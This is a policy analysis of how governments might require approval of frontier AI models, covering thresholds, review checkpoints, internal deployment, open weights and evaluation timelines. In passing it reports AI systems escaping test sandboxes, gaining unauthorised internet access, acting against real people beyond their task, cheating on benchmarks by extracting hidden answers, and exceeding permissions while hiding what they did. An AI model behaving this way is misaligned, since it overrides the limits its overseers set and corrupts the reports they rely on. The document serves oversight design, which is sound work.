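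A test stops being useful when the best models get everything right, because it can no longer separate a dangerous model from a far more dangerous one. The threshold, however, marks a level of danger, so it should rise only if the ability it covers has become less dangerous, for example because defenders have fixed the flaws that such models can find. An agency that raised it merely because most new models exceeded it would be giving up control just as the danger became common. If the threshold stays in place, though, every frontier model may need full review. By December 2025 OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach its "High" capability level in cybersecurity.

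### Fixed levels and relative definitions

A relative definition compares models with each other instead of using fixed scores. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, defines frontier models as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and calls this a moving benchmark. This definition needs no updating, and it is useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for, since those are likely to appear first in the strongest models.

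A legal trigger that covers only models matching or exceeding the best models "today" has a serious gap. Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 90 on some scale, and the best model scores 100. If a rival then releases one that scores 120, a third company's model that scores 100 escapes review, although it is as dangerous as before. "Today" is also ambiguous. If it means the day the law passes, the threshold is fixed at that day's level. If it means the day a model is released, a developer's duties depend on what competitors have already released. Companies may also keep their strongest models private, so a developer could not be sure how capable the best model was.

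Drafters can unintentionally make a threshold relative through their choice of baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic compares expert-level help with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, evaluators would compare each new model with those already on sale. Ten successive releases could then take a novice from helpless to capable without any one of them counting as significant help. A dated baseline prevents this, but it also sends some models to review for abilities that people can already download. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, OpenAI may relax its own safeguard requirements under certain conditions, but it keeps the same capability threshold. A law could likewise allow weaker safeguards in such cases while keeping its threshold fixed.

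President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 combines a capability threshold with official discretion. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The process determines the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. The order contains no compute figure, no comparison with the best current models and no biological test. A model with modest hacking skills and exceptional knowledge of virology would therefore fall outside the definition.

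Classifying the benchmark protects it from contamination and hides the government's knowledge of attack methods, but it also leaves developers unable to tell for themselves whether a model qualifies. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, advised companies to expect that they will need to ask the government, and the order lets them do so while a model is still in development. In late July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, still listed the meaning of "frontier model" as an open question. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. Secrecy is tolerable in a scheme that is voluntary on paper, but a mandatory rule would need at least a public description of the ability being tested, a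 few retired test tasks and a prompt written answer for any developer that asks.

### A worked screening example

Suppose developers submit 40 models a year and a perfect examination would find 4 of them dangerous. The screening test has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, meaning that it flags 90 per cent of dangerous models, and a specificity of 80 per cent, meaning that it clears 80 per cent of harmless ones. In an average year:

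- it flags 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 dangerous models;
- it flags 36 × 0.2 = 7.2 harmless models;
- it misses 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 dangerous models.

The agency therefore sends about 11 models to full review, and a third of them are dangerous. It misses one dangerous model every two and a half years on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing at least one in a given year is about 34 per cent. But the misses may cluster, because a test with no task for a particular ability will miss every model that has it.

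Lowering the cut-off catches more of the dangerous models but also flags more of the harmless ones. The middle row of this table repeats the example, and the other two rows use plausible figures for the same test at different cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Models flagged a year | Share flagged correctly | Dangerous models missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 95% | 4.6 | 61% | 1.2 |
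| Middle | 90% | 80% | 10.8 | 33% | 0.4 |
| Low | 95% | 60% | 18.2 | 21% | 0.2 |

Lowering the cut-off from high to middle adds about 7 unnecessary reviews for each extra dangerous model caught, and lowering it from middle to low adds 36. If an unnecessary review cost a developer $5 million, the low cut-off would cost $180 million for each extra dangerous model caught. That would be worth paying if a missed model had more than an 18 per cent chance of causing a billion-dollar disaster, or a much smaller chance of causing something worse. Legislators can debate these values openly, which is harder when a regulator announces only a passing score.

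The results also depend on how common dangerous models are. If 20 of the 40 were dangerous, the middle cut-off would flag 22 models, 82 per cent of them correctly, but it would miss 2 dangerous models a year instead of 0.4. An agency that kept the same test as models improved would see fewer false alarms and might think the test was getting better, while the number of dangerous models it missed rose.

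Testing for several dangers produces more false alarms. With four tests, each with a specificity of 80 per cent and independent errors, a harmless model would pass all four only 41 per cent of the time. The agency would flag about 21 of the 36 harmless models, compared with about 7 using one test. To get back to 7, each test would need a specificity of about 95 per cent. This is a good reason to limit screening to a few well-chosen dangers.

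### Compute first, then a test, then full review

A rule can use compute first and tests second, because compute is known early and tests measure danger better. A developer notifies the agency when it expects a training run to exceed the compute threshold. Once the model is nearly finished, testers spend a few days running automated benchmarks. If every score is below its cut-off, the developer may release the model. If any score reaches the cut-off, the model goes to full review, where specialists examine its abilities and safeguards in depth.

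Most of the savings come from the models that never reach full review. Suppose screening a model takes two staff-weeks and full review takes 40. Reviewing all 40 models in full would take 1,600 staff-weeks a year. Screening all of them and fully reviewing the 10.8 that the test flags would take 512 staff-weeks (80 for screening and 432 for review), about a third as much. The other 29 models would wait days instead of weeks.

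OpenAI already works this way internally. It runs automated "scalable evaluations" on every covered model and fixes an "indicative threshold" for each evaluation beforehand. A group of company leaders reads the results and can accept them, call for safeguards or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. OpenAI makes all these decisions about its own product, whereas under an approval rule the agency would have to control the thresholds and be able to repeat the tests.

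The compute filter is the weakest step in the sequence. If one dangerous model in four were trained with less than the threshold amount, the filter and the test together would catch only 0.75 × 0.9, or about 68 per cent, of dangerous models. OpenAI's internal rule has no compute filter and applies to any release with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold for which the company has not already prepared safeguards, including distilled models with unexpectedly large gains. The company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with legal duties in mind, depends on compute thresholds. A statute could close much of the gap by requiring developers to notify the agency when a model of any size reaches a cut-off in their own tests. A small developer that never runs the tests would have no results to report, so the agency would also need the power to order an evaluation on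 other evidence.

Checking a random sample of cleared models would reveal little about how many dangerous ones the test misses. Of the 29 models cleared each year, on average 0.4 are dangerous, so an agency that fully reviewed 3 of them at random would find a dangerous one about every 24 years. Reviewing the models that scored just below the cut-off would be a better use of its time. Screening also fails if a model underperforms because the testers made too little effort or because the model detected that it was being tested. Both problems are more likely with a cheap automated test than with a long examination.

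### Keeping the threshold up to date

A legislature cannot replace a benchmark every few months. Even the yearly review that Anthropic proposes to governments may be too slow to keep a threshold based on test scores current. Anthropic issued five versions of its own policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would also revise its framework.

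Companies can rewrite their own policies at any time, but a US agency changing a binding rule normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's federal proposal defends this procedure because public consultation makes it harder for industry to shape the rules in private and helps companies plan. It also points out that whoever defines a benchmark for AI self-improvement decides what counts as dangerous. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop such measures with developers, who would supply some of the data. CAISI needs their expertise, but it should choose the cut-offs itself and publish its reasons.

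Splitting the rule between a statute and an agency schedule would reconcile most of these demands. The statute would define the harms, the abilities and the baseline year, which should change rarely. The schedule would list the tests and cut-offs, with a short comment period for routine changes. When a benchmark leaks or models reach its maximum score, the agency could replace it immediately and take comments afterwards, as US law already allows when an agency can show good cause. The agency would run the old and new tests on the same models so that the new cut-off represents the same level of danger. If the old cut-off was 50 per cent and models with that score got 30 per cent on the new test, the new cut-off would be 30 per cent.

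The choice of agency matters as much as the procedure. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that an intelligence agency makes the designation under the June order, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NSA knows more about attacks on computer systems than any civilian regulator, but it has no comparable expertise in biology and does much of its work in secret. CAISI could maintain the whole schedule and take classified cyber tasks from the NSA, making one civilian office responsible for every cut-off. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that usable clearances and channels for sharing such material do not yet exist.

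## Deciding which events need approval

The law must specify when the developer of a model above the threshold has to stop and wait for approval. Most proposals require approval before public release. The law could require it earlier, before training or before the company's own staff use the model, and could require separate approval for publishing the weights. An early check can prevent more kinds of harm, but the authority has less evidence and delays more work.

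### Five possible checkpoints

| Approval before | What the authority knows by then | Harm it can still prevent | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large training run | Planned compute, data and security; results for earlier models | Any harm from the model, including theft of its weights | The whole project |
| Internal deployment | Test results for finished or nearly finished weights | Escape or sabotage inside the company; unsupervised AI research | Research that would use the model |
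| Limited access | Fuller test results and an early version of the safeguards | Misuse by outsiders; leaks through partners | Feedback from testers; early defensive uses |
| General release | Tests of the final safeguards; reports from early users | Misuse on a large scale | Sales and public use |
| Publication of the weights | All of the above, plus any record of use as an online service | Misuse of copies that nobody can recall | Outside research and products built on the weights |

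Before training, the authority can only forecast what a model will be able to do, so it would have to judge the company's security and testing plans instead. The permission would therefore resemble a developer licence. Leaving 16,000 H100s idle at $2 an hour each would also cost about $770,000 a day, or $23 million for a 30-day review, although a developer could avoid most of this by applying while the cluster was busy with other work. It would probably be more useful to agree in advance when training must pause for tests. In a six-month run, tests after two and four months would reveal a dangerous ability within about two months of its appearance, if they can detect it.

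None of the three main bills in Congress appears to require permission to start training. The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which presumably include compute. Emergency orders under the July FRONTIER Act can also apply to development, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026).

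Limited access is difficult to define. The bill in the US House of Representatives counts giving a model to a third party as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This exception is sensible because outside red-teamers need access before release. Under an approval rule, though, a developer could call thousands of paying customers "testers" to delay applying for approval. A limit on the number of testers, or a ban on charging them, would make that harder.

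General release is the best single checkpoint for misuse of an online service because evaluators can test the finished product with its safeguards before the number of possible attackers rises sharply. The MONITOR Act requires approval at this point. OpenAI's federal blueprint also calls for a mandatory evaluation then, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the evaluator could not block the release.

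### The case for covering internal deployment

Approval at release does not cover the period when only the developer uses the model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies will deploy their most advanced systems internally first, which makes internal deployment a key source of both benefits and risks. Suppose staff use a model for three months before the company applies for approval, and the review takes another month. The model will have done four months of work, some of it on its own successor, before the authority decides. It may have had access to training code and large amounts of computing power, which ordinary customers never get. If it wrote flawed code or sabotaged a safety test, the effects could carry over into the next model.

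Two incidents in 2026 made these concerns more concrete. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides reports in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that an AI system broke out of its testing environment during an internal evaluation and compromised another organisation's production systems. No federal agency knew about it beforehand. Lorica (2026) recounts in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration in September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards.

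Both incidents support oversight inside companies, but they are weaker evidence for approval before internal deployment. The first happened during an evaluation, and an approval rule would require more evaluations. Preventing a repeat would take security standards for the places where developers train and test models. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new AI regulation, considers such standards the least controversial of the current proposals.

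Existing rules do not cover companies' internal use of AI models well. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market (quoted in a guide to frontier regulation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models). A company that kept its best model for its own research might argue that the Act did not apply. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that ambiguity about scope could leave internal systems outside both European and American rules.

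American proposals mostly rely on disclosure. A federal draft of June 2026 would have required large developers to publish how they decide on internal use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and the July FRONTIER Act has a similar requirement. Under both, the company would still make the decision. Anthropic proposes that developers publish a risk report every six months, which would cover internal models only if they were substantially riskier than the ones customers can use.

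The SAFE AI Act draft goes further and would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. However, Hashim and colleagues describe the Commerce Secretary as having the power to block release, so a company might have to let evaluators test a model before using it internally, but not need permission to use it. CAISI could separately require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors have emphasized public release more than internal use. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Representative Celeste Maloy says companies should show they have done their homework before their systems "go into wide use".

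### Would approval slow every experiment?

Developers make and try out many versions of a model as they build it. If a company made 10 versions a week and each needed a three-day review, it would need 520 reviews a year, with more than four under way at a time on average. Researchers would often have moved on before a review finished. Safety researchers would have to wait too, including those who study dangerous models to build defences.

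It is also unclear which uses should count. Lorica asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline is already taking part in recursive self-improvement. He also asks who would decide that a model was safe enough to help build its successor, and doubts the company's own assessment would be sufficient.

Some proposals would instead require three to nine months of public use before a company could use a model for internal research. Lorica objects that public use may not reveal what happens when a model has access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems. The rule would also expose the public to a model before the company could use it for research. If a company released a new model every three months, its researchers would be using models one to three generations behind its latest release.

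The complaint about delay is convincing against a rule that covers every version, but much less so against one that covers only large steps. Under the narrower rule, staff could run any version in a sealed test environment without approval. The company would need approval before a materially more capable model could change training code, start large training runs or work for long periods without human review. A company that took three such steps a year would need 3 internal approvals instead of 520.

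The authority would need evidence to decide how long is too long. Under the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representative Whitesides introduced with Representative Pat Harrigan, federal evaluators could ask developers to estimate how much AI-driven development work is completed without human review and to explain their methods. The bill provides for monitoring rather than approval, but a year of these estimates would help the authority choose a trigger.

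### When an update needs a fresh review

Developers keep updating models after they go on sale. If one approval covered all later versions, a company could get permission for a weak model and strengthen it afterwards. But most updates are minor, and reviewing all of them would take staff time the authority needs for serious cases.

A law could require a fresh review after any of four kinds of change:

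- **More training compute.** An inspector can check this from records, but it misses changes that involve no training, such as switching off a filter.
- **Materially greater ability.** This is closest to the danger, but someone has to test every update to find out whether it applies.
- **Materially weaker safeguards.** This catches a model that has learned nothing new but now answers requests it used to refuse.
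- **New tools or permissions.** A model that can run code on other people's computers or spend money can do more harm than the same model in a chat window. Many new tools are harmless, though, so this test produces unnecessary reviews.

Anthropic's framework uses the ability and safeguard tests to decide when a developer must publish a new system card, a document that describes a model's test results and risks. The July FRONTIER Act uses the term "substantial modification", which means a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature, that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. This definition is nearly circular, because the developer has to know whether an assessment is necessary before it knows whether the change counts. It may also miss a model that has been retrained but is offered through the same product. The Commerce Department would have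 180 days to write clearer criteria.

Suppose a developer starts from an approved model and ships an update every three weeks, or 17 a year. The ninth update replaces the model with a new one, trained with twice the compute, that scores 6 points higher on a capability index. The other 16 each add 2 per cent to the training compute and 1.5 points to the score. Updates 6 and 12 materially weaken a safeguard, and updates 3, 7, 9, 11 and 15 add a tool or permission. The law treats a gain of 5 points as material, and every review resets the baseline for later comparisons.

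| Test for a fresh review | Updates reviewed | Reviews a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every update | All | 17 |
| Compute up by a third since the last review | 9 | 1 |
| Compute up by a tenth since the last review | 5, 9, 14 | 3 |
| Ability up 5 points since the last release | 9 | 1 |
| Ability up 5 points since the last review | 4, 8, 9, 13, 17 | 5 |
| Weaker safeguards | 6, 12 | 2 |
| New tool or permission | 3, 7, 9, 11, 15 | 5 |
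| Ability since the last review, or weaker safeguards | 4, 6, 9, 12, 16 | 5 |
| Ability, safeguards, tools, or a tenth more compute | 3, 6, 7, 9, 11, 12, 15 | 7 |

The baseline for comparison makes a large difference. The developer's models gain 30 points over the year, but if the law compares each version with the one released before it, 24 of those points come in steps too small to trigger a review. Comparing each version with the last one the authority reviewed closes this gap. Anthropic's wording compares a new model with those the developer has "previously deployed", which is reasonable for deciding when to publish a document but would leave the gap open in an approval rule.

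Adding the safeguard test to the ability test does not increase the number of reviews in this example, because reviews prompted by weaker safeguards also reset the ability baseline. Adding the other two tests brings the total to 7, and the increase is entirely due to new tools. An authority could reduce the total by listing the permissions that matter, such as control of laboratory equipment, and ignoring the rest.

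Someone would still have to screen all 17 updates for gains in ability. If screening takes two staff-weeks and a full review takes 40, the combined ability and safeguard test would take 234 staff-weeks a year for this developer. Fully reviewing every update would take 680, and if each review took a month, the next update would be ready before the authority had decided on the previous one.

### Open-weight models

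Approval to run a model as an online service should not include permission to publish its weights. The July FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, and an approval rule could do the same. When assessing a release of weights, evaluators would have to assume that the safeguards will fail. Training a 400-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of examples, which may well be enough to stop it refusing requests, takes about 2.4 × 10^19 operations. That costs about $34 in chip time at the same rental price as before, although the necessary hardware is harder to arrange than one might expect at that price.

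Thousands of people may modify the weights after release, and no authority could review every version. The original decision therefore has to cover modifications that a capable attacker could afford. Evaluators could spend, say, $100,000 training the model for the dangerous task. That would buy about 7 × 10^22 operations, enough to train the same model on another 30 billion tokens. If the modified model reached the cut-off, the authority would refuse publication even if the unmodified model scored far below it. Attackers will also have better tools in later years, so the cut-off needs a wider margin than for an online service.

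A law could also require a period of online use first, so the developer could watch for abuse. Six months without any detected abuse would be mildly reassuring, but the online service's safeguards would have hidden some of what the model can do without them.

Refusing approval has greater drawbacks for an open-weight model than for an online service. Outside researchers can examine open weights in ways that a company's interface does not allow, and organisations can run them without sending private data to the developer. A company whose online service fails a review can often strengthen the safeguards and reapply, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to remove the dangerous ability itself, for example by leaving the relevant material out of the training data, and then show that attackers could not cheaply restore it.

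### Models made abroad

A government can require approval before a foreign company sells access to a model in its territory, and can fine the company or block its payments if it does not comply. These measures work much less well for weights that a foreign company posts online. The best Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed models by months, so a capability that the authority keeps off the domestic market may soon be available to download.

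If the lag is four months and the authority refuses a model in January, the ability stays out of general circulation until about May. That is long enough to patch many software flaws but not to build biological defences. Foreign developers may shorten this lag by distilling closed models. Anthropic proposes that companies monitor for unauthorised distillation and report it to the government and to each other, which might preserve some of the lag.

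The authority can at least test foreign open-weight models without anyone's consent. It can download a model on the day of publication and run the same screening it uses for domestic ones. It usually can't check the developer's computing records, so the decision to test should depend on the model's ability rather than reported compute. A bad result would come too late to prevent publication, but the authority could warn owners of vulnerable systems and forbid domestic companies to offer the model as a service.

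The duties in the July FRONTIER Act fall on entities that train frontier models, so an American cloud company that hosted an unmodified Chinese model would apparently have none. An approval rule could instead require the host to apply. Most business customers then couldn't buy access to a dangerous foreign model from a domestic supplier, and American developers would not face a stricter rule than companies that resell foreign models. Individuals with enough hardware could still run such a model themselves. Domestic developers would object that they had to wait while foreign rivals published freely, and the longer reviews take, the stronger that objection would be.

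## Running the safety evaluation in weeks

Once a developer applies for approval, evaluators have to find out what the model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and how far they can rely on the developer's own evidence. They can do most of this in about a month if the filing is complete and the tests are ready beforehand. Outside evaluators have usually had three days to three weeks, often to examine only one of the four main dangers.

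### What the developer files

By the time it applies, a developer has normally been testing the model for some time, so the evaluators can begin by checking its work. Anthropic's framework for governments lists most of the documents they would need, although it would have developers publish them rather than submit them for approval. A full filing would contain:

- a risk report that explains how each danger could arise, what the developer's models can do, which protections apply and how much risk remains;
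- the model's test results, with the methods, transcripts of the runs and earlier models' scores on the same tests;
- a description of the safeguards for the release, such as filters, customer checks and monitoring;
- a description of the security program for the weights, the computers that train and run the model, outside partners and internal staff;
- a log of incidents and of every change to the model since testing.

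The transcripts and the log go beyond Anthropic's list. The filing should include incidents because they can change what a good test score means. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations, which nobody could have learned from the model's benchmark scores.

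Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, gives an idea of how much a risk report has to cover. It covers the threat model, the monitoring of training, and the model's abilities, such as keeping secrets and reasoning out of sight. A developer can write the parts on threats and security while the model trains and add the evaluation scores at the end, so the paperwork need not delay the application by much.

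Under OpenAI's federal blueprint, a company would write its own report and decide what to withhold from it. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends a fixed list of contents and a confidential, unredacted copy for the regulator. A fixed list is especially useful in a short review because an official can check for gaps on the first day instead of discovering them in the second week.

### What evaluators need access to

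Evaluators need the final model, a second version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, the model's visible reasoning, plenty of computing power, and company staff who will answer questions. OpenAI provided much of this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) received the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) through an online interface, along with a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning text, a guide to running the model with OpenAI's Codex tools, and updated answers to a questionnaire.

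The version without refusals is particularly important in biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI had switched off its external biological filters, but the model still fully or partly refused 23 per cent of the attempts at one task. In a test of protein-design tools, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining attempts.

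Refusals can also hide a dangerous score. The older GPT-5.4 refused 35 per cent of SecureBio's questions on human pathogens. A model that refused that many and answered 60 per cent of the others correctly would score 39 per cent overall, below the 45 per cent cut-off in the earlier biology example. If a user found a way past the refusals, the same model would score 60 per cent.

Company staff can save evaluators a lot of time. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It ran only a few tests of its own, over 10 business days. No outside team could have run 212 benchmarks and studied the results in that time. But the conclusion depends on the company's honesty. Evaluators should therefore rerun a random sample of the reported tests, and the law should penalise false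 answers.

Anthropic's framework would let an agency treat giving evaluators too little time or access as a violation, which would give the developer a reason to cooperate. It would also require anyone with access to a less protected version of the model to guard it properly. Evaluators could publish their concerns as long as they kept confidential information out. METR did not have that freedom with GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warned readers not to mistake the arrangement for formal oversight.

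### The tests in each domain

Automated tests in all four domains can run at once on separate copies of the model. If a suite has 300 tasks and the model attempts each one 10 times, at an average of two hours per attempt, the suite would take 6,000 hours on one copy and about 20 hours on 300 copies. Extra copies don't shorten a single task that takes the model three days.

**Cyberattack.** The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs capture-the-flag exercises in simulated environments, and a batch takes a day or two. Attacks with many steps take longer. GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks of this kind. Experts who attack a hardened browser or operating system with the model's help probably need two weeks, since they have to follow up whatever it finds. Evaluators can build the simulations and try them on older models long before the filing arrives.

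The cyber tests are themselves dangerous. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most work around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed the test design. Under an approval rule, a similar pause would delay every model awaiting a cyber evaluation unless another secure site could take over.

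**Biological weapons.** SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, which was enough for a prepared team to run four question sets, a benchmark of three computer-based tasks and another of nine tasks with biological design tools. On the 322-question virology test, the model scored 52 per cent, higher than any of the experts who had taken it. Three specialists also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with two checkpoints of the model. SecureBio did not systematically test resistance to jailbreaks, so it could not tell whether a highly motivated user would get past the safeguards.

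Trials with people take longer. The table of contents in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists expert red-teaming, automated tests and a virology protocol "uplift trial", which measures how much the model's help improves people's work. Desk-based trials can fit into a review if participants are recruited beforehand, but laboratory trials have to take place between reviews.

**Loss of control.** Testers put the model in a sandbox, a simulated environment that restricts what it can reach, and see whether it can get out unnoticed. They also give it ordinary work in which sabotage would be easy. Two weeks is a reasonable allowance, mostly because someone has to examine the transcripts. But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that there is no agreed way to measure this danger. Another important question is whether training has merely taught a model to evade the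 company's monitoring, which METR considers "impossible to validate" in a conventional evaluation before release. Answering it requires deep access to internal systems.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes a longer investigation inside the developer, covering internal incidents, whether the company's agents could get away with serious harm, and how much automation is speeding up research. METR's two earlier risk assessment exercises ran from February to March and from August to October 2026. Such an investigation covers the company's practices as well as one model's weights, so it can take place between releases and supply evidence for the next filing.

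**Automated AI research.** Over 10 business days, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Trials with human researchers can also be fairly quick. In a pilot, METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave each person eight hours of active work to speed up a training script. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered one task and compared two AI models, so the figure does not show how much either model speeds up research compared with working unaided.

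### A four-week timetable

A review could spend 2 business days on automated tests, 10 on longer work in the four domains, 5 on following up the results and 3 on the report. That makes 20 business days, or four weeks, if four teams work side by side. One team taking the domains in turn would need 50 business days.

Evaluators can save more time by starting before training ends. Testing an early checkpoint a month before the filing would show whether the test software works with the model and which domains need the most attention. The results would be provisional because the last stages of training can add abilities, but the evaluators would begin the formal review with working tools and a list of questions.

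| Time after filing | What evaluators can establish | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Scores on automated tests in all four domains; whether a sample of the developer's results holds up | Whether better tools would raise the scores; how the model behaves in long tasks |
| 2 weeks | Results of expert red-teaming and long tasks; easily found weaknesses in the safeguards; cheating in the test runs | Whether repaired safeguards hold; the upper limit of the model's abilities |
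| 30 days | The effect of better tools and fine-tuning; a second attack on repaired safeguards; whether behaviour changes when a test looks real | How much novices gain in a laboratory; very rare misbehaviour |
| 90 days | Results of a small laboratory study; patterns in internal incidents; the effect on the company's own research | Abilities and jailbreaks that users find after release |

These estimates assume a prepared team and a complete filing. The 30-day row is consistent with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard, gives the same figure for substantially novel systems. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes both.

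Extending the evaluation from two weeks to 30 days mainly gives testers time for a second round. If they break a filter on day 8, the developer can repair it by day 15 and the testers can attack it again. With only two weeks, the authority would have to decide based on a promised repair. Two weeks may well be enough for a modest update to a model the same team has already examined.

### How much time evaluators have had

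Public records of access are patchy. miclchen used an AI model to gather the records from system cards and evaluators' reports and spot-checked the results. The table adds two later METR evaluations.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" in METR's account |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
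| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2 to 3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
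| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

None of these evaluations had 20 business days of documented testing. The shortest ones left little time for new work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, before the 5 February launch. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it declined to give any formal assessment.

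Even the longer evaluations were narrow. METR examined only whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic, or would do so with the new model, Opus 5.5. It did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or assess the model's alignment. An authority that wanted clearance in four domains would have to combine several such reports and check for gaps between them.

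METR's results also show how quickly models can outgrow a test. Its main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when a model succeeds at it half the time. In November 2025, METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and judged it a low-risk improvement on earlier models. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the general trend and some extra information from Anthropic.

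Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol even harder to measure. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted such attempts as failures, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

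A longer review of either model would have helped only if METR had also had harder tasks and tasks that were more difficult to cheat on. This was still a problem in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Someone has to write such tasks between reviews, so an authority that spends its whole budget on reviews will gradually lose the means to conduct them.

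### How OpenAI's tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer's own tests can find a problem that capability scores would miss. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

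The company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and expected the successor to be much better at working without human help. Internal testing found that the successor did not follow its operators' instructions closely enough. It used outside tools and services and went beyond its assignments without asking permission. It was also more deceptive, trying to hide what it had or hadn't done during a task, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report. The two failings make each other worse, because a user who relies on the model's account of its work may not notice that it has exceeded its instructions.

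An exam in virology or hacking would not have revealed either failing. Testers have to give the model long assignments with working tools, then compare its account of what it did with the computer's log. A prepared team could do several hundred of these comparisons within two weeks. The loss-of-control tests should include them, and the developer should include its own results in the filing.

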